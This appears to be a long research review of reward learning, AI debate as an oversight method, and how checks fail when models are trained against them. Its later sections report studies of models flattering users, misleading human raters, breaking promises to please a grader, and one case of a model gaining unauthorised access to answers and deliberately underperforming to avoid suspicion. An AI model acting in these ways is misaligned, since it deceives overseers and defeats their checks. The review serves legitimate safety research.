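In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the learner's assumptions, whereas researchers usually try to make the assumptions fit people better. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. In one clip, the vehicle might collect coins while driving away from the destination, and in the other it might head straight for the destination but not arrive before the clip ends. A learner that assumes people add up the points within a clip predicts that they will prefer the first, while one that assumes people judge the quality of the decisions predicts that they will prefer the second.

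The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one of these assumptions.

| Method | People per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant score beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Significant shift towards either assumption |
| Training people to work out the score | 10 | Significant shift towards either assumption |
| Changing the wording of the question | 9 | Significant shift only towards adding up points |

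For the third method, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In most cases, rewards learned from steered answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from unsteered answers. But the result was worse when people had learned to add up points, which the researchers attribute to an identifiability problem. In another version, where the vehicle could enter tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted people towards a different one.

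Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This is plausible for their game, where steering made a vague question clearer. But the experiment can't show that steering leaves people's values unchanged, because the researchers had told everyone what to value. Steering counted as a correction in the game because there was a known score to recover, but a question about two heart patients has no such score. Asking which choice has "better immediate outcomes" might lead people to favour the patient who would die first, while asking about "better decision-making" might lead them to think about years of life.

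To tell the difference, researchers could steer two groups towards different assumptions and have each group's learner use the assumption that group was given. If both learners recovered the same weights for years of life and urgency, the steering would have changed only how people expressed their values. If the weights differed, at least one group's answers would partly reflect the steering.

### Systems that stay unsure and ask

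Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues instead conclude from this ambiguity that a system should never treat a learned or written reward as final. In 2016, they proposed what researchers now call *assistance games*, in which a person and a system share a reward but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the person, who may act partly to teach it.

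Asking questions can improve such a system's decisions. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent chance to a hospital panel putting years of life first and a 40 percent chance to the panel putting urgency first. A decision is worth 1 if it serves the panel's real goal and 0 otherwise, so acting immediately is worth 0.6 on average. If the panel answers questions correctly 90 percent of the time, asking first is worth 0.9 minus any loss from asking, such as delay. The system should therefore ask whenever that loss is below 0.3. It can also keep several rewards that fit the same data and ask only when they lead to different decisions. A system that kept both rewards from the surgeons' example would ask before it stopped using the risky hearts.

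*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence too. A designer usually picks a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind. If s is the stated reward and w a possible true one, then

P(w | s) ∝ P(w) × exp(k × V(s, w)) / Z(w)

Here V(s, w) is how good the behaviour produced by s would be according to w in those situations, k is how carefully the designer chose, and Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the possible stated rewards add up to 1. In the researchers' example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight across lava. Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as no evidence about lava, and a cautious robot goes round it. But a cautious robot may avoid anything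 unfamiliar, including useful things.

Both proposals need a model of human error, and a wrong model can make them fail. Suppose the panel puts years of life first, but the survey prints urgency in red, which leads all five members to answer "urgency". A system that assumes each member errs independently 10 percent of the time multiplies the odds in favour of urgency by 9 for each answer. The odds go from 3 to 2 against urgency to about 39,000 to 1 in favour. The system then has no reason to ask again, and if a member later objects, it will treat the objection as an error. If its model had included the common cause, it would have counted the five answers as one. The odds would have been only 6 to 1, and answers to a better-designed question could still have reversed them.

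Uncertainty therefore helps only if the system gives some weight to the kind of mistake people are actually making. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the system can't simply consider every possible kind of mistake, because it would then learn nothing from any answer. They also cite work showing that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

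### Evidence that would settle the question

Behaviour alone is provably compatible with every goal, but experiments can test whether particular assumptions about people are good enough. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that the crucial issue for learning from observed behaviour is whether a slightly wrong model of people leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. It concludes that researchers should probably give up on this approach if small errors can ruin the result.

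Researchers could study this by giving people a goal, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, and then hiding information or setting tight deadlines so that the participants make realistic mistakes. If learners with imperfect models of those mistakes still recovered a reward close to the assigned goal, that would be good evidence for reward learning.

Nobody can assign people their own values, so the best available test for moral questions is whether different methods agree. The same surgeons could compare pairs of patients, compare yearly results and answer again some weeks later. Researchers would then check whether the rewards learned from each set of answers lead to the same choice of patients at a hospital with different donors. Agreement would be encouraging, although all the methods might share a bias. If a surgeon's choices between patients conflicted with her choices between yearly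 results, the researchers would have to show her the conflict and ask which view she would give up, because collecting more answers of either kind would not reveal this.

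## Do judges reach better verdicts after a debate?

A hospital panel may know exactly what it wants from a heart policy and still misjudge whether a particular policy will achieve it. Debate should help, because an opponent has a reason to point out what the panel would miss. The theory assumes that the judge rarely makes mistakes, but real judges get tired, hold prejudices and can be swayed by a well-told story. Researchers have therefore measured how often judges are right after a debate. In the experiments below, the debaters were people or existing AI models told to argue for an answer, and nobody trained them on the verdicts.

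The results depend heavily on what researchers compare debate with. Some compare judges' answers before and after a debate. Others compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. They usually assign that answer at random, so the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

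### Early experiments

Tests with handwritten digits in 2018 were promising, but experiments with written arguments in 2022 were discouraging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts that debates about reading-comprehension questions often made judges no more accurate than simpler methods did. These debates lasted only one or two turns.

Judges reached more accurate verdicts after debate than after consultancy in two studies where the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested this with human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with language models. In the experiment with language models, two models with access to a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in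 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text too. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right passages.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong side. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

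Human judges reached wrong verdicts for other reasons. In the 2023 study, they often ended the debate too early. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the 2024 study with the science-fiction stories, attributes most wrong verdicts after debates to the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations. Better debaters could fix that problem, but they couldn't stop a judge from ignoring a correct objection.

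### Judges who already have an opinion

Surgeons and patients judging a debate about heart transplants will already have opinions, whereas judges have no strong feelings about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge answered true or false before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

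| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. They emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 points among sceptics, a lead that could be due to chance. Debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy, while if anything it helped the sceptics.

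In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people's beliefs are weaker. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs.

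The participant then chose between two more specific statements, each consistent with one of the general beliefs. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the United States funded research into such flights but concluded that they were not viable. The participant chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

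Because the two groups were balanced, this design can detect harm as well as benefit. If nearly everyone had started with a false belief, a debate that merely made people change their minds would have looked like a success. Here, such a debate would mislead about as many people as it corrected. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another.

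The study had 507 participants in five conditions. Among the 92 who only read a debate and then answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, with 19 people switching from a wrong answer to the right one and four doing the reverse. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 switching away from it, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

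The increase of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and a group with an unlucky start tends to improve somewhat anyway. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them with other judges, started at 52 and 50 percent and gained 11 and 4 points from the reading alone. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent, which is still a real improvement. The debate group's final accuracy was also only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could arise by chance in groups this small.

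Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something about the subject or had only picked a winner. Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4 percent, almost the same as that of participants who answered the debated question. This is encouraging, but the group was too small to show that they did better than guessing.

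### A consultant who is wrong half the time

In both studies, the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Developers hope that AI systems answering hard questions will be much more reliable than that, so comparing debate with this kind of consultant may overstate debate's advantage.

The results from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much. Their judges gave the right final answer in 84 percent of sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37 percent of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If judges reacted in the same way to a consultant that told the truth a share p of the time, then

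accuracy = 84p + 37(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this gives about 60 percent, as in the experiment. At p of about 0.7 it gives 70 percent, which is what judges achieved after debates, and at p = 0.8 it gives about 75 percent. So one honest but fallible adviser could have helped these judges more than a debate did.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic situation. They told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model had answered three of the four correctly. People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after questioning the model. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting all its answers.

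Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, in effect a debate with one turn each. Their accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, and the researchers found no significant benefit overall. But these participants did better on the questions that the model had got wrong, and they moved less towards the model's answer in general. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the model's errors in advance, so it needs repeating.

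If that result holds, it matters more than the overall average. A judge who accepts everything does well if the AI system is usually right, but provides no check on it. Looking for more information does not necessarily make people more critical. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

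### Critics who know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues gave debate a harder test by comparing it with open consultancy. An AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it would have rejected. A weaker AI model saw the problem and the solution and decided whether it was correct.

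The researchers did not simply count correct verdicts, because a judge that approves everything can look accurate. Instead, they calculated an *F1 score* for the correct solutions and another for the wrong ones. For the wrong solutions, the formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, and precision is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong. The final score, *macro-F1*, is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70 percent. But its F1 scores are 82 for the correct solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 41.

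The table shows how much the score changed when a critic took part. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
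| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The changes for the last two pairs could be due to chance.

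In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about equally good. The debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs, so that advantage was not enough by itself. The judges in the unsuccessful pairs also tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. These two differences always occurred together, so five pairs cannot show which matters more.

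Debate helped mostly by exposing wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them. Approving a wrong solution is the more serious error when verdicts serve as rewards, because it rewards a system for a wrong answer. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. On the programming problems, a second consultant helped less than a critic, so the benefit did not come merely from giving judges more to read.

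Results were more mixed for the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have had little to learn from the debaters, while Gemma may have been unable to assess their arguments. The human judges knew less about these subjects than the debaters, but could still follow their arguments, which were limited to 100 words per turn.

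In another version, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent afterwards. This is weak evidence about whether debate can correct an AI judge, because the researchers told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard strong reasons. The model may have been following the first instruction.

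If judges fail because they can't assess the arguments, a format that gives them less to assess might work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simpler points that the judge can verify. In the heart example, they might agree on everything except whether the survival forecast left out patients who died in their first week. But the original argument for making debaters opponents was that each would have a reason to expose the other's lies, and cooperation weakens that reason.

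### When style changes the verdict

Debaters can also win without better evidence. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the evidence but not invent any. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit the judge's first impressions.

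These changes moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points. A debate that would otherwise have split the judges evenly would split them about 59 to 41 in that side's favour. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was precise enough on its own to rule out chance.

The researchers first tested each debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote the debates that failed. The result therefore shows what rhetoric can do when it has been selected to work on AI judges, and ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a debater trying to win would select its arguments too. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges who preferred them were not necessarily responding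 to length.

The paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers did not test the same techniques without an opponent, as in consultancy, where nobody would be there to object. The results therefore can't show whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable to these techniques.

Judges were also right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and in each the same side always spoke first, so the stories in which the honest side went second may have been harder. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on matters such as motive. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look at physical evidence would help, but it would be easy to test.

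*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much an AI judge's verdict in a legal case depended on who was arguing. AI advocates of different ability argued each side of 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no accepted right answer.

Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports that the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average across 20 AI systems, and 90 percent in the most uneven contests. If the advocates' ability made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent. Suttle and Lillis think it should be possible to persuade judges, since otherwise hearing the parties would be pointless. A stronger advocate might win because it finds a better legal argument. But when no answer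 is known to be right, it is hard to say how much of its advantage is deserved.

The proposed form of AI debate uses two copies of the same system, which reduces this problem. It can't remove the problem entirely, because the false side of a question may be easier to argue well.

### When juries help

Several judges may be harder to mislead than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When the votes of more confident judges counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result in the study.

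Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges who had read a debate but not discussed it with anyone were already right about 61 percent of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the groups talked and 62.2 percent afterward.

Voudouris (2026) argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively unrelated, but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias. Suppose each juror is right 80 percent of the time on ordinary questions, but only 30 percent of the time on questions that touch a blind spot they all share. Their errors are otherwise independent.

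| Jurors | Ordinary questions | Blind-spot questions | Overall, if 30% of questions touch the blind spot | Overall, if 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 69% | 49% |
| 7 | 97% | 13% | 71% | 46% |

A larger jury is more accurate on ordinary questions because the majority outvotes the occasional mistake. On blind-spot questions, the majority is usually wrong and outvotes the jurors who are right. The jury still does better overall if only a few questions are of this kind. But Voudouris warns that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, which would make a larger jury less accurate than a single judge.

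AI models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) combined five small language models into every possible jury of three. The best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes. When the models debated each other, they also did worse than the strongest participant did alone.

Carro and colleagues found a similar problem when AI judges discussed a debate. With seven copies of one model, discussion changed accuracy from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. With a mixture of models and assigned personalities, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Forcing panels of three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The mixed panels differed in both model and personality, so it isn't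 clear which kind of variety helped.

Adding a statistician and a patient to the heart panel would probably help more than adding two more surgeons from the same hospital. Asking the panelists to vote separately before any discussion would also stop one confident member from spreading a mistake to the others.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes down to three differences.

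| Difference | Debate looks better when | Debate looks worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The debaters have facts that the judge lacks | The judge already has the relevant facts |
| Judge | The judge can check an objection and does so | The judge can't follow it, or just repeats it |
| Baseline | A consultant argues for a random answer | A usually reliable AI system gives its own answer |

Whether debate helps depends on the task and the judge. Debates about texts hidden from the judge succeeded, while many about visible texts did not, and the same format helped some AI judges and harmed others. Much of debate's large advantage over consultancy on COVID-19 claims came from the choice of baseline, because the consultant was wrong half the time and made judges' verdicts much worse.

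But the baseline can't explain all the results. Elasky and colleagues used a fair one and still found large gains, even though the judges could see the whole problem. Their critics gave judges something they could verify, such as an input on which a program fails. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues asked participants without expert knowledge to assess claims about law and medicine, and an older model generated the arguments for the two answers. A critic is probably most useful when its objection is hard to find but easy to check.

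Some objections to a heart policy, such as the gap in the survival forecast, are of this kind. A panel would have much more trouble judging a dispute over two statistical methods, and might then favor a well-written argument over a sound one.

### Questions without a known answer

Nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers otherwise can't tell whether a verdict has improved. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions for this reason. A debate might change people's views on such a question, but that alone wouldn't show that their judgement had improved.

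The findings should carry over to the factual parts of a value judgement. If a debate corrects a panel's mistaken belief that a policy would shorten waiting times, the panel can apply its values to more accurate information. But experiments on COVID-19 claims or detective stories can't show that debate helps people choose a better trade-off between years of life and deaths on the waiting list.

Debate could even bias verdicts towards an AI system's own values. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debates on subjective questions and found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. This may favour the truth on factual questions, since a capable model is often right, but on questions of values it would favour whatever opinion the model had acquired in training. The judge's prior beliefs also played a significant role in that study, but the judge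 was an AI model, so people might respond differently.

Researchers can still test whether a verdict about values is stable. They could change the speaking order, have different models argue each side, and ask the same judges again a few weeks later. Some reversals would be normal, since people in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues sometimes reversed close decisions without hearing any arguments. If judges changed their minds much more often than that when only the debaters had changed, their verdicts would be weak evidence of their values.

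A stable verdict isn't necessarily a good one, because a judge could be consistently prejudiced, and a judge who changes their mind may have learned something important. To test whether a judge did, researchers could take the fact the judge cites as the reason for the change and state it in one plain sentence to people who haven't seen the debate. If these people change their minds about as often as judges who saw the debate, the debate probably worked by informing the judges. Otherwise, the way the debaters presented the fact may have made the difference.

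### An experiment that would settle more of it

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to four groups and give every group the same difficult questions. The first group would answer alone, the second would see an AI system's answer and reasons, the third would see those plus one critique, and the fourth would see a full debate. The questions would need answers that experts could establish without relying on the AI system and that participants couldn't look up.

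The system should be right on, say, 80 percent of the questions, and participants should know this. Both the system and its opponent should be free to use any rhetoric that might help them win. The researchers would report accuracy separately for the questions the system gets wrong, because those are the ones where a judge is most needed.

The experiment would have to be much larger than those so far. Researchers need about 1,100 independent judgements per group to reliably distinguish 75 percent accuracy from 80 percent. The main debate group in the study by Carro and colleagues had 92. If a critique helped people reject the system's wrong answers without making them reject many more of its correct ones, that would be strong evidence that debate helps judges. If the full debate did no better than the single critique, developers could leave out the rebuttals to save judges' time.

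## Do the checks hold when AI systems are trained against them?

In the debate experiments above, nobody trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts. If developers use those verdicts as rewards, the debaters will learn to do whatever wins more often. The same applies when developers train a system against a reward model or a behavioural test. A check that works well on today's answers may fail on the answers that training produces, because training favours answers that the check overrates.

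### How training finds a reward's errors

Suppose an AI system writes reports advising a hospital on heart policies. At first, 89.9 percent of its reports are ordinary and worth 0 to the hospital, and 10 percent are good and worth 1. The remaining 0.1 percent contain an impressive but wrong survival forecast and are worth −1. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third kind a 2, so it scores 999 of every 1,000 reports correctly.

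The table uses the formula for the best policy under the penalised training objective. A higher tilt strength means training optimises more strongly for the reward.

| Tilt strength | Average score from the reward model | Average real value | Reports with the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 32% |
| 6 | 1.79 | −0.60 | 80% |

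Training improves the reports up to a tilt strength of about 3. Beyond that, their real value falls while the score keeps rising, so someone who saw only the scores would think training was still going well.

A small enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how small it must be depends on how rare the rarest answer is. Let δ be the reward model's average error on its data, and suppose that every possible answer makes up at least a share p of the data. A single answer's score can then be wrong by at most δ/p, and a policy that maximises the learned reward loses at most δ/p compared with the best policy. In the example, δ is 0.003 and p is 0.001, so the guarantee allows a loss of 3, which is more than the difference of 2 between the best and worst reports. A language model can write so many different answers that p is close to zero, which makes the guarantee useless for any average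 error a developer could realistically achieve.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of people, so they could calculate the "true" score of any answer. They then trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised against the imitations, the true score rose and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

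### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward make no difference, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this by working out which answers gain probability during training. In their simplest case, the pressure on a policy to give an answer y more often is

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Here π(y) is how often the policy currently gives answer y, and r(y) is that answer's reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than an excellent but rare one.

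Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The upward pressure on an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, almost 18 times as much. The policy therefore moves to the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gains, so the policy moves straight to it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

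Errors are usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because the answer then gains no probability. They are also harmless if the policy almost never gives the answer, but the proof of this covers a fixed length of training. The longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be, with the limit shrinking exponentially. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore do serious damage in a long one, as in the example of the hospital reports, where a very rare kind of report took over.

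The theory assumes a very simple policy and a single prompt, so the researchers also tested it on real language models. They trained four small models with 13 reward models each and compared two ways of predicting which reward model would work best, ordinary accuracy and a measure that ignores errors that are harmless under the theory. The second usually predicted better, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

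### What human approval has taught models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who like being agreed with tend to rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings rewarded this behaviour.

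Users noticed the flattery quickly. It would be worse if training on approval produced mistakes that people cannot notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For the passages, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgements of similar answers or on general votes on chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

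The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
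| Passages, general votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tended to try.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but they object to this evidence for it. The percentages in the table are therefore an unreliable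 guide to what ordinary RLHF does.

### Models that aim at the grader

During training, a *grader* (a reward model, an AI judge or a program) scores everything the model does. The model may also learn a strategy more general than any particular trick, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions.

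To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the leadership values.

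In one test, the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise nearly 87 percent of the time even before it had read any of the invented documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It became honest once it believed that honesty would score well, and its honesty had come to depend more on this belief during training.

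The same trend appeared unevenly across 14 coding tests whose documents concerned trivial matters such as quotation marks. Late versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers more than early versions did. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of two other parties, such as users and developers, training made little difference. Other models showed related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

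None of these versions of o3 had received safety training, and OpenAI did not release them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT breaks promises. The trend is more worrying because it weakens two of the checks described earlier. A model that optimises for the grader's approval will tend to pass any test it recognises as a test. If developers then train it against a fault, it may learn only that graders penalise that fault in that setting.

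Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to exploit their rewards in training also misbehaved in situations unrelated to that training. Højmark and colleagues found a possible link between the cheating and the wider misbehaviour. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and by an average of 86 points in a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to defy its instructions, but this can also have unwanted effects.

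### Training with a critic

Supporters of debate hoped that training with an opponent would prevent such tricks, but for years there was little evidence either way. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first success. In both projects, the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time, so neither project could show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

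Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with difficult competition-style mathematics problems. A model playing "Alice" solves a problem and explains the solution. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training and does not see the correct answer. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour.

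In the debate condition, a critic called "Bob" reads Alice's solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. Their rewards sum to 1, so if six of eight votes favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. A single model learns both roles, with different instructions for each. In a third condition, a program replaces the judge and rewards Alice for matching the correct answer. Developers could not do this on the tasks that debate is meant for, but it shows how much the model could have learned from a perfect reward.

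The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own, and Alice initially solved slightly fewer. The table shows Alice's highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With one more decimal place, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

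(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

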